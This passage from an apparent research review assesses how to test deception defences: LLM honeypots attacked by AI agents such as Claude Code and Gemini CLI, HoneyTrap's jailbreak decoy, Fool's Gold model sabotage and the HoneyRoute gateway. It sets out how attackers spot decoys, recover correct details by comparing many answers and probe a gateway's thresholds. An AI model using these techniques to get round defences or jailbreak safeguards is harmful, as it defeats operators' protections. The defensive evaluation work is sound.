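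The tester also needs to know that the attacker could have succeeded without the deception. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, the automated attacker ARTEX broke into the real application in only 20 of 40 tasks when no deception was in place. On the other 20 tasks, a failed attack with deception in place would be little evidence that the deception had worked.

### How Honeyval controls a trial

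*Honeyval* includes controls for both the attacker and the decoy. It uses 16 small web applications, including a forum, a wiki, a shopping cart and a login service. Each has a written specification of the requests it accepts and the replies it should give. The decoy is a language model that reads the specification and makes up a reply to each request, with no application behind it. The attacker is an AI agent with one fixed goal for each application, such as deleting a database table, changing the administrator's password or getting a script onto the server.

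In the main task, the agent attacks the decoy. It has the same specification as the decoy, and its instructions warn that the application might be a honeypot. If the agent believes it is attacking a honeypot, it should say so and leave. It may also give up once it is sure the application is secure.

In the second task, the same agent attacks real versions of the applications, some with a vulnerability and some without. Software checks whether each attack on a vulnerable version worked, which shows how capable the agent is. This task also gives the false-positive rate, the share of real applications that the agent flags as honeypots. The third task involves no attacker. Functional tests send legitimate requests to the decoy and check its replies against the specification. The agent's and the decoy's instructions stay the same across tasks, so the results of the controls apply to the main task.

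The researchers tested five inexpensive language models as decoys and four agents as attackers. Two agents were simple programs they built around Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other two were the coding tools Gemini CLI and Claude Code, running on the same models. Each agent attacked each decoy five times per application, or 80 times in all.

On the vulnerable real applications, Claude Code achieved its goal 98.8% of the time and Gemini CLI 88.8%. The simple agents succeeded 68.8% of the time with Claude and 58.8% with Gemini. Claude Code's failures to spot a decoy are therefore more informative than the simple Gemini agent's, which might just reflect a weaker attacker.

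### How often the agents detected the decoys

| Agent | Share of language-model decoys detected (range across the five models) | Requests sent to language-model decoys | Requests sent to rule-based decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent with Gemini 3 Flash | 22% (15% to 28%) | 71 | 12 |
| Simple agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% (3% to 19%) | 63 | 19 |
| Gemini CLI | 49% (38% to 60%) | 85 | 51 |
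| Claude Code | 15% (4% to 31%) | 96 | 40 |
| Average | 24% | 78.5 | 30.7 |

On average, the agents detected the language-model decoys in 24% of runs and sent them 78.5 requests. They recognised most of the simpler decoys, which followed fixed rules, and sent them only 30.7 requests.

The average of 24% varied by only about one percentage point between repetitions, but it depends heavily on which agents took part. Gemini CLI and the simple Gemini agent used the same language model, yet one detected more than twice as many decoys as the other. A fifth agent could easily fall outside the range of these four, so a tester should report each agent's results separately and repeat the trial when new agents appear.

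Gemini CLI's 49% is less impressive given its false positives. In a separate experiment with one of the decoys, it flagged 33% of decoys and 26% of real applications, an advantage of only 0.07. If those rates come from 80 attacks on decoys and 160 on real applications, the 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.19, so Gemini CLI may have been guessing. The true uncertainty is larger because the attacks reuse the same 16 applications.

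In the same experiment, the researchers varied how much Gemini CLI knew about the application. When it had only a list of the addresses that accepted requests, it flagged 45% of decoys and 32% of real applications. With no information, it flagged 34% and 28%. The researchers suggest that having to explore the application helped the agent recognise decoys when it had only the list. But with no information it had to explore even more, and it did no better than with the full specification.

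### What a flag is worth to the attacker

Flags are less reliable when decoys are rare, as an earlier example showed, and decoys usually make up a much larger share of the systems in a trial than of those an attacker would meet elsewhere. Suppose an attacker scans 1,000 systems, of which 5% are decoys. The attacker detects decoys at Honeyval's average rate of 24% and is assumed to wrongly flag 10% of real systems.

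| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| Real systems | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Only 12 of the 107 flagged systems, about 11%, are decoys. Avoiding all 107 would reduce the share of decoys among the remaining systems only from 5% to 4.3%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1.3%. With Gemini CLI's rates of 33% and 26%, about 6% of flagged systems would be decoys, which is hardly better than picking at random.

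If half the systems in the trial were decoys, 71% of the same attacker's flags would be correct. A tester should therefore report the detection rate and the false-positive rate, which don't depend on how common decoys are, and then calculate the share of correct flags for a realistic proportion of decoys.

An attacker could test a flagged system again instead of abandoning it, though. If the second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, 23% of the systems flagged twice would be decoys. In practice, the two tests would probably make some of the same mistakes, because a real application that looks odd once is likely to look odd again.

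### Accuracy, speed and detection

A decoy that passes more functional tests might be expected to fool more attackers. The results for the five models don't clearly support this.

| Decoy model | Functional tests passed | Median delay | Detected, average of four agents | Requests received, average of four agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.5% | 3.3 seconds | 16% | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.3% | 13.7 seconds | 30% | 72 |
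| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0% | 3.7 seconds | 21% | 78 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 76.2% | 9.6 seconds | 33% | 82 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 71.2% | 4.3 seconds | 21% | 91 |

GPT 5.4 Nano failed more than a quarter of the functional tests, but agents detected it less often than Claude Haiku 4.5, which failed fewer than a tenth. One likely reason is that the agents had no working copy of the application to compare the decoy with. Real software has bugs, so an agent that receives a wrong reply can reasonably take it for an ordinary bug. Another possible reason is that the tests consist of legitimate requests, while an attacker sends malformed ones that the specification may not cover.

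When the agents explained why they had flagged a decoy, they commonly mentioned replies that broke the specification or contradicted earlier ones, and they repeatedly cited slow replies and timeouts. The researchers saw no clear correlation between delay and detection, but on average the agents detected the slower models more often. They detected the three models with delays under five seconds in 16% to 21% of runs, and the two slower models in 30% and 33%. Five models are too few to establish a correlation, and a fast decoy can still be detected often. In a later experiment, Gemini CLI detected a decoy running on DiffusionGemma, which replied in 0.6 seconds, 50% of the time, compared with 38% for Gemini 3 Flash, which took 2.5 seconds.

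Functional tests are worth running because they take little effort and find faults that any visitor could notice, but their pass rate can't replace a trial with attackers.

### Why long engagement doesn't prove belief

In the last column of the table, the number of requests rises steadily as the share of functional tests passed falls, so the least accurate decoy received the most. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs and may be due to chance. Another plausible explanation is that faulty replies make agents try again.

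A further experiment shows the problem more clearly. To save money, the researchers added a small model that decided whether the decoy needed to see the earlier requests before replying to a new one. If the small model wrongly decided that it didn't, the decoy could contradict itself. This change reduced the share of functional tests that the DiffusionGemma decoy passed from 89% to 28%. Gemini CLI's average number of requests rose from 82 to 130, and its detection rate rose from 50% to 82%. The length of the runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 65 requests, but the same change to the Gemini 3 Flash decoy also raised requests from 83 to 110 and detection from 38% to 66%.

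A tester who looked only at engagement would have chosen the version that agents recognised as a decoy most often. The extra requests may have come from agents investigating contradictions before deciding whether it was a decoy. Telling the decoy to insist it was secure also raised both engagement and detection.

The comparison between 78.5 and 30.7 requests needs care for the opposite reason. The agents had instructions to leave once they detected a honeypot, so detecting the rule-based decoys early would have shortened those runs. The request counts therefore partly measure detection as well as engagement. To establish a baseline for normal engagement, the tester should count how many requests the same agents send to a real application that they can't break into. A decoy that receives many more requests than that may be confusing them.

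It also helps to record when the attacker first expresses doubt and to count the requests before and after that point separately. Request counts can exaggerate effort, because an agent can write one short script that sends fifty requests. The number of different techniques the attacker tries is often more useful to a defender who wants to study attacks. If the decoy's only purpose is to waste the attacker's time, even requests from a suspicious attacker count as success.

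An attacker's final report is better evidence of belief than its request count, which can't show whether the attacker was deceived into passing a false result to its operator. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of the 110 valid runs with deception. In 20 of those 30 runs, it had no working exploit, so it must have accepted the bait without breaking into anything.

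Honeyval's design could be adapted to test a decoy chatbot. The tester could make two private copies of the production model, one easy to trick and one well protected, and put a random code word in each copy's hidden instructions. The decoy's instructions would contain a fake code word. Agents with the same goal and budget would then try to extract the code word from each system, and could report any system they thought was a decoy. The easy copy would show whether the agents were competent, and a report that either copy was a decoy would be a false positive.

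### HoneyTrap's measures of misleading and cost

*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for chatbots against jailbreaks, which are messages designed to make a model break its safety rules. The attacks start with innocent questions and become more harmful over several turns. Four agents, each a language model with its own instructions, handle the conversation. One delays the attacker with vague answers, and another gives long, technical-sounding answers that suggest progress but contain nothing useful. A third coordinates the replies, and the fourth writes a report on the attack.

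Li and colleagues tested the defence on 100 harmful dialogues of three to ten turns. A judge model scored each reply for harm from 1 to 5, where 2 stood for a misleading reply. They then calculated three measures:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of dialogues with at least one reply scored 4 or 5 |
| Mislead success rate | Share of dialogues with at least one reply scored exactly 2 |
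| Attack resource consumption | Average number of tokens used per dialogue, added up over all its turns |

The mislead success rate was 53% to 67%, depending on the model the defence protected. The attack success rate was 6% to 14%. On a check sample, human annotators put the mislead success rate at 54%, while a second judge model put it at 42%.

Despite its name, the "mislead success rate" describes the replies, not whether they misled anyone. The attacks came from a prepared set of dialogues, so an unconvincing reply didn't change the attacker's next message. The rate could be high even if every human attacker would have seen through the replies.

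For comparison, Li and colleagues tested four ordinary defences that add protective text to the prompt but involve no deception. The best reached a mislead success rate of 24% to 32%, depending on the model, so many replies evidently score 2 just because they are vague. HoneyTrap's improvement of 25 to 35 percentage points over the best ordinary defence is therefore a better estimate of what the deception added than its full rate of 53% to 67%.

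Requiring only one misleading reply also favours long dialogues. If each reply had an independent 10% chance of scoring 2, a three-turn dialogue would count as misleading 27% of the time and a ten-turn dialogue 65%. A dialogue can count as both misleading and successfully attacked if one reply scores 2 and another scores 4. A tester should report the share of misleading replies as well as the share of misleading dialogues, and separately count the misleading dialogues in which the attacker also got what they wanted.

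Attack resource consumption has a similar weakness. When the number of turns is fixed, the token count can rise just because the decoy writes longer replies, which use the defender's resources. Li and colleagues report an increase of 39% to 62% over the ordinary defences on one model, but elsewhere they report an overall improvement of 149% and consumption 19.8 times that of "baseline scenarios". They don't make clear how these figures relate. A more useful measure would count only the resources the attacker uses, including any extra turns they choose to take, and compare that total with the defender's.

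The protected models are also old, with the versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 dating from 2023 and those of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 from 2024. Newer models respond differently to jailbreaks and write more convincing text. The percentages may therefore not apply to a decoy built today, though the problems with the definitions would remain.

### What people mark as traps

*Honeyquest*, the questionnaire in which people mark lines they would exploit or avoid, tested 25 kinds of trap on 47 people, of whom 35 were security professionals and 12 took part in hacking contests. As controls, it included some texts with signs of real weaknesses and 80 that were ordinary file listings, configuration files and web traffic. Participants gave 3,669 answers and took a median of 19 seconds per text.

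Participants marked the trap as something to exploit in 37% of answers to texts that contained one, and recognised it as a trap in 15%. They also mistakenly marked a trap in 9% of answers to ordinary texts. Subtracting 9% from 15% gives only a rough estimate of their advantage, because any line of an ordinary text could cause a false positive, while only the planted line counted as a correct detection. A joke about a "penguin-powered server" in a response header was among the lines most often marked as a trap, though it wasn't planted for the study. It received 27 trap marks, as many as any planted trap.

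The most tempting traps looked valuable without being too obvious. Participants wanted to exploit a file called "private-key.pem" in 66% of 32 answers and a backup archive in 61% of 38, too few answers to be sure which was more tempting. They wanted to exploit a file called "passwords.txt" in 46% of answers but marked it as a trap in 49%. They hardly noticed a fake logging address, marking it for exploitation in at most 14% of answers and as a trap in at most 3%.

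These rates should also be compared with a baseline from ordinary texts. Participants found something to exploit in 44% of answers to these, the same rate at which they marked real weaknesses and higher than the 37% for traps. Some said afterwards that they thought it "better [to] mark too much than too little". People who are asked to look for weaknesses will find them in harmless text, so the 37% rate doesn't show that the traps were unusually tempting.

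The study also measured whether traps distract people from real weaknesses. Participants saw the same text with and without a trap, which gave 216 pairs of answers across five traps. They marked the real weakness in 40% of answers without the trap and in 31% with it, a relative fall of 22%. The combined result was statistically significant, but only two of the five traps had a significant effect on their own. The comparison doesn't show whether the deception mattered or any interesting extra line would have had the same effect. A tester could find out by adding a harmless but eye-catching line to a third version of the text.

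Questionnaires are probably better at ranking traps than at predicting how many attackers will fall for them. An earlier study placed files on public file-hosting services and recorded how often attackers tried to download them. For the three file names that Honeyquest also tested, the rates were 22%, 9% and 5%. Honeyquest's participants marked the same names for exploitation in 51%, 43% and 17% of answers. The order was the same, though three names would match in order by chance one time in six. The questionnaire's rates were two to five times those in the earlier study.

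The same method can be used with AI attackers. *Rouxii* (2026) adapts it for an automated penetration tester and includes two questions that differ only in whether they mention deception.

### What each kind of trial can show

Trials in which people attack a decoy are rarer than questionnaires, and usually small. Bridges and colleagues list studies of language-model honeypots with 4, 5, 12 and 18 people, and one with 89. In the smallest, four security professionals attacked both a real server and a decoy without knowing in advance that either might be a honeypot. The design is good, but four people are too few to establish a detection rate. If the true rate were 53%, all four would still miss the decoy about 5% of the time.

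Small trials are valuable for improving a decoy because even a few experts can find a serious tell and explain how they found it. Experts can also draw on experience with the real service, which an AI agent lacks. Bridges and colleagues doubt that a simulation alone will ever convince a skilled human, because it can't actually run an attacker's program.

AI agents make large controlled trials practical. Honeyval's main comparison involved 1,600 attacks on language-model decoys, far more than a tester could ask of human experts. An agent can attack the same system again with no memory of the previous attempt, so the tester can change one feature of the decoy at a time. Bridges and colleagues argue that language-model honeypots are also best suited to deceiving these agents, since simple scripts don't need such an elaborate decoy. But results from AI agents may not apply to people, or to agents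 with better models and tools.

A public deployment attracts real attackers, but few of them examine the decoy closely. Bridges and colleagues describe a three-week deployment in which simple scanning scripts produced 99.2% of the activity. Once the researchers excluded the scans, the average session lasted 5.83 commands on the best language-model honeypot and 2.96 on the conventional honeypot Cowrie. The difference is real, but sessions this short reveal little about an attacker.

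In two other datasets, only 0.58% and 0.048% of connections led to a genuine attack session after login. At those rates, a defender would need about 17,000 or 208,000 connections to observe 100 such sessions. These figures come from servers open to the whole internet. A gateway that diverts suspicious chatbot requests would collect a different and probably more relevant group of attackers. In either setting, when a session ends early, a defender can seldom tell from the log whether the attacker recognised the decoy or had finished.

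| Kind of trial | What it measures well | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Which bait people notice, want or distrust | How many would act on it in a real attack |
| Human attack exercise | Which tells experts find, and how | Detection rates, because few people take part |
| AI agents | Detection and false positives under controlled conditions | How people or newer agents would behave |
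| Public deployment | What real attackers do | What they believed, and why they left |

A defender can use the cheaper methods to decide what to test with the more expensive ones. A questionnaire can help choose the bait, and AI agents can compare many versions of the decoy. A few experts can then attack the best version and a private copy of the original without knowing which is which. Once the decoy is in service, the gateway can send diverted attackers at random to either the new decoy or a simpler one. Both decoys would then face the same mixture of attackers, so the defender wouldn't mistake a temporary rise in attacks for an improvement in the decoy.

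## Testing against attackers who expect a decoy

Honeyval warned its agents that they might be facing a honeypot, but did not explain how the decoys worked. Real attackers can find out more, because Jin, Russinovich and Abdou and colleagues have all published their methods.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, testers should tell the attacker everything about the method except the secret. In HoneyModels, the secret is the random key behind the watermark. In HoneyRoute, it includes the gateway's thresholds and the fake credentials that the decoy plants. In Fool's Gold, the attacker has all the defended model's weights, so the secret is the undefended original. If the secret leaks, a defender can retrain a classifier with a new key or plant new credentials, but can't make the original model private again.

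Attackers can have three kinds of knowledge, and a tester should vary each one separately.

| What the attacker knows | What they can do with it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| That decoys exist | Doubt what they see and look for confirmation | Warn half of the attackers |
| How the decoys are made | Look for particular tells and avoid whatever raises an alarm | Hand over the design and code, but not the secret |
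| What the original would have said | Compare answers directly | Provide recorded answers or a copy of the original |

*Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes an early case study that separated the first two. Three red-teamers, professionals who attack networks to help improve their security, attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart. The first time, they didn't know about the decoys and launched 83% of their exploits against them, although only 19% of the machines were decoys. The second time, they knew decoys were present. They became more cautious and switched from attacking Windows XP machines to Windows 7, but this didn't help them avoid the decoys, which imitated both.

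For the third attack, the researchers falsely told the team that the network contained decoys. The team confidently labelled some real machines as decoys and never worked out that there were none. Before the last attack, the team received the decoy system's user guide and marketing material. They still found the decoys harder to identify than they expected, but they now knew what triggered an alert and used slower, older tactics to avoid triggering one.

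Learning how the alerts worked helped the attacking team far more than learning that decoys existed. But the study followed only one team, had no control group, and let the team learn from each attack before starting the next.

### Comparing many answers from one decoy

An attacker who knows how Fool's Gold works will expect false answers but has no original to check them against. They can still ask the same question many times and compare the answers. To measure how much this helps, Russinovich drew 64 answers to each of 24 requests, took the most common value for each critical detail, and checked whether the combined answer had every detail right.

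| Defended model | Single answers with a fatal flaw | Fully correct after combining 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 90% | 8.3% (2 of 24) |
| gemma-4-31B | 86% | 25% (6 of 24) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51% | 62.5% (15 of 24) |

With so few requests, the 95% intervals are wide, about 2% to 26% for Qwen3-14B and 43% to 79% for Qwen3.5-27B. They don't overlap, so the two models almost certainly differ. Looking only at single answers would have shown that Qwen3.5-27B was wrong about half the time, but not that an attacker could recover most of the correct results.

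Comparing answers helps when the correct value appears more often than any single wrong one. Suppose 30% of answers give the correct value for some detail, and the rest are spread evenly over ten wrong values. Any one answer is probably wrong, but the correct value will be the most common of 64 about 99% of the time. Comparison misleads when one wrong value is more common than the correct one. If 40% of answers give the same wrong value and 30% are still correct, the wrong value will outnumber the correct one about 80% of the time with 64 answers, and almost always with 640.

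Russinovich found that agreement between answers was a good guide to the truth on one defended model but a bad one on another. The test simulated an attacker who accepts a combined answer only when the vote is decisive. On the defended Qwen3.5-27B, this attacker accepted 13 of 24 answers, and all 13 were correct. On the defended Qwen3-14B, with a larger set of 74 requests, the attacker accepted 15 answers, ten of which had a false critical detail. The same method was right 98% of the time on the undefended Qwen3-14B.

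A decoy that is wrong only occasionally offers almost no protection against an attacker who compares many answers to the same request. Early in training, when 20% to 40% of single answers had fatal flaws, combining 64 answers gave fully correct results for 83% to 92% of requests. That was at least as good as the results from the undefended models.

The choice of attack matters too. Russinovich also tried selecting one whole answer out of four. On Qwen3-14B, the answer that agreed best with the others was no more likely to be sound than one picked at random. A tester who stopped after that test would have been badly wrong to conclude that comparing answers was also useless on Qwen3.5-27B.

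These tests need a control, because a low recovery rate means little if the method also fails on an undefended model. Russinovich required the method to give fully correct results for at least half of the requests to the undefended version. Three of the eight models failed this check, so they have no valid result. A fourth, Qwen3.5-122B, passed according to the automated judge, but human reviewers put the undefended model's rate at 29% and 38% in two sets of answers. Its defended rate of 37.5% is therefore poor evidence of resistance.

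The grading causes part of this problem because it compares each detail with one reference answer and can mark a valid alternative as a failure. An audit found that about 40% of the details marked as not recovered belonged to coherent alternatives, so the true recovery rates may be higher than those in the table.

### Checking answers and using outside information

An attacker may also be able to check details, for instance by consulting an expert. Russinovich simulated this for Qwen3-14B with a checker that could confirm or reject a proposed detail but not supply a missing one. With no checking, the attacker who accepted only decisive votes got a fully correct answer for 4% of requests. Checking half of the details raised this to 16%, and checking all of them to 42%. Checking could not recover 20 of 100 critical details because none of the 64 answers gave them correctly.

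Outside information can supply what the decoy leaves out. When Russinovich trained the tampered Qwen3-14B further on another model's unchecked answers, the share of its own answers with fatal flaws fell from 83% to 30%, and the share of critical details it stated correctly rose from 16% to 38%. After training on deliberately falsified versions of the same material, the flaw rate was 87%, so the improvement depended on the information being mostly true.

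An undefended model given the same training on unchecked answers also stated 38% of the details correctly, so by this measure the defence no longer made any difference. The attacker was still worse off than someone with an untouched undefended model, which stated 53% correctly. But if the original were public, the attacker could simply use a copy of it, which would defeat the defence completely. Russinovich used public models as stand-ins for unreleased ones, so the results describe what the method might do for a future release. They don't show that anyone could now protect those eight models.

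A tester should report the decoy's performance along with how many answers the attacker received and how much outside help the attacker had. Knowing only that half of the answers are wrong doesn't tell a reader what an attacker can get from the decoy.

### Attackers that HoneyModels and HoneyRoute have not faced

Abdou and colleagues list among their paper's contributions an evaluation against adaptive adversaries, meaning attackers who adjust to the defence. However, their reported experiments use three standard attack algorithms, two of them limited to five iterations, and the statistical comparison of adversarial examples. None of the algorithms is designed to avoid a watermark, so the results don't show how HoneyModels would fare against an attacker who had read the paper.

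The defence may do worse against attackers who expect a decoy. The algorithm that looks for the smallest change to an image reproduced the least of the watermark, even though nobody had designed it to evade this defence. Abdou and colleagues also describe earlier detectors of adversarial examples that failed once researchers strengthened or modified the attacks.

They invoke Kerckhoffs's principle but assume that the attacker doesn't know whether the classifier contains a trap. A stricter test would tell the attacker that it does. The attacker could train similar classifiers with their own keys, practise making adversarial examples that contain as little of the watermark as possible, and then attack a classifier whose key they have never seen. If the defender's detector caught far fewer of these examples than of the standard ones, the design would depend on attackers not knowing about the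 trap.

Jin tested HoneyRoute against attackers who knew about the gateway. In one test, a language model rewrote 40 attacks over four rounds, each time keeping the version with the lowest suspicion score. Only one attack fell below the gateway's threshold, though with a sample of 40 the true evasion rate could be as high as 13%. In another test, a language model wrote 43 conversations designed to escalate too slowly or unevenly for the gateway to detect, and the gateway detected 42.

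Both tests measured whether an attack could slip past the gateway to the production model. They don't show whether an attacker who reached the decoy would recognise it. Jin's paper says that these attackers remain untested or only partly tested:

- attackers trying to copy the model's weights or behaviour
- attackers looking specifically for signs of a honeypot
- attackers who mathematically optimise a conversation against the gateway's rule for spotting escalation
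- attackers with access to the internal calculations of the model that scores requests
- attackers who send repeated requests to estimate the gateway's thresholds

The gap for copying attacks matters because Jin recommends the replica against them. An attacker could also realistically have access to the scoring model, since Jin built the gateway on a publicly available one. A recognisable decoy would make the thresholds much easier to estimate. An attacker who can tell which model replied knows whether the gateway diverted each request, and can reword a request until the gateway stops diverting it.

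### The Tularosa study

The Tularosa study is the largest of these experiments on people who expect deception. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the results of 123 professional red-teamers who each spent a day attacking their own copy of a simulated network. The network had 50 real machines and, for about half of the participants, 50 decoys that looked real in a scan but on which every attack failed. Some participants in each group read the sentence "There may be deception on the network."

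Many participants used EternalBlue, a well-known Windows exploit, so the study counted how often a detection system recorded its use against real machines. It also counted the successful exploits that participants reported.

| Condition | Participants | EternalBlue alerts on real machines, average | Successful exploits reported, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 3.87 | 8.4 |
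| No decoys, warning | 28 | 3.82 | 4.8 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.90 | 2.3 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 0.87 | 1.9 |

Participants made the least progress when they faced decoys and had been warned about possible deception. Warned participants chose more decoys as targets in the main attack tool, an average of 3.4 compared with 1.7 for those without a warning. They also set off their first decoy alert sooner, after 12 minutes instead of 21, apparently because some went looking for the deception. One later wrote that they had wasted a lot of time looking for it.

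That participant was also the only one to identify any decoys correctly, but mistook several real machines for decoys. "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot," the participant reported. Counting only the correctly identified decoys would have made this person look good at detecting decoys.

The warning did not increase every kind of contact with decoys. Eleven warned participants triggered a login attempt on a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned participants. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret this as a sign that warned participants had made less progress, since logging in comes later in an attack. It could also mean that some were reluctant to log in to a machine they distrusted.

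Falsely warning participants that decoys were present had no statistically significant effect. Some participants blamed their failures on deception that did not exist, but this doesn't show that the warning slowed them down. A false warning might still be useful. Participants who received one reported 4.8 successful exploits on average, compared with 8.4 in the control group, and individuals varied so much that a study of this size could miss a real effect. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that the simulated network was too tidy and that a real one would contain more oddities for attackers to misinterpret.

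The evidence for the decoys themselves is stronger, but it has weaknesses. Adding 50 decoys doubled the number of machines, so part of the delay may have come from attackers having more machines to search. A third network with 50 extra real machines, all well protected, would have shown how much the deception added. The researchers also compared many outcomes and omitted non-significant findings for lack of space, so some of the published differences may be due to chance. At least one p-value appears to be a misprint. The published value for the use of stolen credentials is 0.0034, but the test statistic corresponds to about 0.034.

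### How a warning changes the route

Warned attackers may also take different routes through a network, which could leave a decoy in the wrong place. In *‘It's Not Paranoia If They're Really After You’*, Reeves and Ashenden (2025) asked ten offensive security professionals to plan a route through a map of a simulated network with 972 points, such as users and computers. After the participants explained their plans, the researchers told them, falsely, that some points were decoys and had them plan again.

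Four participants could not give a specific new route. For the other six, average route length rose from 6.7 to 7.7 points, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.109). Six decoys, placed by an algorithm that assumes attackers take the shortest route, would have caught every route planned before or after the warning. With fewer than six, the decoys would have caught a smaller share of the later routes than of the earlier ones, so attackers' awareness may matter most when a defender has few decoys.

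The participants' comments show how suspicion of decoys can keep attackers away from a real weakness. One was pleased to find a session belonging to a default administrator account, but said after the warning that it might be better to avoid it because it looked so tempting. Others said they would check whether a user existed on LinkedIn, and one suggested that a sophisticated attacker might buy the decoy product to see what its decoys looked like. A tester can allow for both tactics by letting attackers search the web and experiment with a private copy of the decoy.

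Reeves and Ashenden suggest that 40% of participants would have looked for an easier target. That goes beyond their data. The figure comes from the four participants who gave no second route, and being unable to plan a route during an interview is different from abandoning an attack. The study also had no group that planned a second route without hearing about decoys, and some people might choose a longer route just because they are asked to think again.

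### Making real machines look like decoys

Defenders can also create doubt by making real systems look more like decoys. Attackers will then flag more real systems by mistake, and their advantage will fall. Researchers call it two-sided deception when a defender disguises decoys as real systems and real systems as decoys.

*Decoys in Cybersecurity* (Aggarwal, Du and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 48 people who had passed a quiz on basic cybersecurity but were not professional attackers. Each person faced a simulated network of 40 machines, half of them honeypots, and earned points for stealing files from real machines but lost points for stealing from honeypots. One group saw ordinary honeypots with well-known giveaways, such as outdated software and empty folders. A second group saw honeypots that looked like real machines. A third group saw these too, along with real machines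 that looked like honeypots.

Participants aimed a larger share of their attacks at honeypots in both disguised networks than in the ordinary one. Disguising the real machines too made no statistically significant difference compared with disguising only the honeypots. The groups also did not differ significantly in their share of successful attacks on honeypots or in their final scores.

The increase in attacks may have come from a change in how often attacks succeeded, rather than from deception. Aggarwal and colleagues made this change as part of the disguise. Attacks on ordinary honeypots always worked, while attacks on disguised honeypots worked 40% of the time, so attackers needed an average of 2.5 attempts to succeed. Attacks on real machines worked 40% of the time without a disguise and 80% with one.

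Suppose participants could not tell the machines apart, chose equally between them, and kept trying until each attack succeeded. Honeypots would then receive 29% of attempts in the ordinary network, 50% when only the honeypots were disguised, and 67% when the real machines were disguised too. These shares rise in the same order as the published results, even though the participants' ability to recognise honeypots is the same in all three cases. A fairer test would keep the success rates equal or count each machine once, however many times a participant attacked it.

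The experiment therefore doesn't show that two-sided deception works better than disguising the decoys alone. Two-sided deception is also harder to apply to a chatbot. Giving the production model some of the decoy's habits would make the two harder to tell apart, but customers would have to put up with those habits.

### Does a decoy have to go unnoticed?

In the Tularosa results, decoys had the most effect on people who knew that deception was possible. Ferguson-Walter argues that this contradicts the assumption, made by many researchers, that deception works only while it stays hidden. Both views can be right, because attackers can suspect that decoys exist without being able to identify one.

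Suppose unwarned attackers flag 10% of decoys and 5% of real systems. If a warning raises these rates to 50% and 45%, the attackers' advantage is still 0.05, but the warning has helped the defender because attackers now avoid almost half of the real systems. If the rates instead rise to 50% and 10%, the advantage grows to 0.40 because the warning has prompted attackers to look for signs they can recognise.

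A tester can find out which has happened by running trials with and without a warning on both the decoy and the original. Estimating the change in advantage takes roughly four times as many trials in total as estimating a single advantage with the same precision.

Whether suspicion hurts the defender also depends on the decoy's purpose. If the goal is to delay attackers or raise an alarm, suspicion can help, as long as attackers continue to touch decoys while investigating. It can also help Fool's Gold, because an attacker who knows it gives false answers has reason to distrust all its answers. Avoiding suspicion matters more for a decoy built to observe attackers, because someone who suspects that a replica is recording them may stop revealing their methods or feed the defender false information.

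The evidence that suspicion helps defenders comes from network decoys, and I would expect it to apply less well to chatbots.

 

Checking whether a machine on a network is a decoy takes time and may set off an alarm, but an attacker may need only a few hundred cheap, harmless-looking questions to check a chatbot. Warning attackers about decoys could therefore prompt them to run a test that identifies one. Defenders shouldn't count on suspicion to protect a decoy model unless warned attackers have failed to identify it in trials.

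### When to test again

A test result applies to one version of the decoy, one version of the original and the attackers who took part. Several events can make the result out of date.

| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Someone publishes the method, the code or a tell | Whether attackers who have that material can identify the decoy |
| A key or planted credential leaks | Whether the leaked secret still helps after the defender replaces it |
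| The original changes | Fidelity and distinguishability, using the new original's agreement with itself as the baseline |
| The defender changes the decoy or gateway | The previous tests, plus a search for new tells |
| A new attack method or more capable attacking model appears | Trials with both the new attacker and the old one |

Keeping the old attacker in the trials helps explain why a result changed. If only the new attacker identifies the decoy, attackers have probably improved. If the old one now identifies it too, something about the decoy or the original has probably changed.

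If the private original behind a Fool's Gold model becomes public, the developer should stop relying on the defence for that model, because no further testing will restore the protection.

Jin's HoneyRoute releases a new version of its gateway only if an automatic check shows that it meets minimum standards for catching attacks and stays within a limit on false positives. Three daily versions passed in September 2026. The check protects against updates that make the gateway worse at handling familiar requests, but it doesn't show whether the decoy still resembles the production model or whether the gateway can catch a new kind of attack. Jin also recommends that each deployment recalibrate the rule for spotting escalation.

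Russinovich applied Fool's Gold to Qwen3.8-27B, a model released after the method and test requests were fixed. In a fresh set of 100 requests, 52% of the defended model's answers had fatal flaws, compared with about 10% for the undefended model in the main evaluation. The effect on single answers therefore carried over to the newer model. Whether the method also resists combining answers on this model is unknown, because Qwen3.8-27B was one of the models on which that test was not valid.

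Defenders should also retest on a fixed schedule, since they may not hear about a disclosure. The probes that Vetterl and Clayton used to identify honeypots left no meaningful log entries, so an attacker could have recognised a decoy months earlier without the defender noticing.

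## Checking that the decoy is useful and leaves the real service unharmed

Judging a decoy's viability requires measuring both its harm to people it isn't meant for and its benefit to the defender. Harms include lower accuracy, longer waits, misrouting and false information. Benefits include attacks caught, load kept off the real service and damage to stolen copies. Harms and benefits should be scored separately, because a combined score can hide serious harm to a few customers behind a large benefit to the defender.

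To measure harm, the tester runs legitimate traffic through the service with and without the decoy and compares the results. The tester should also compare the decoy with the simplest alternative, usually refusing the request, because a decoy that achieves no more than a refusal adds risk without added benefit.

### What HoneyModels' 69.5% means

The abstract of the HoneyModels paper says that the method can "reveal 69.5% of adversaries". In the results table, however, the detector caught 54.0% of the attacks on handwritten digits. The 69.5% is its accuracy on those digits, which also counts the legitimate images it classified correctly.

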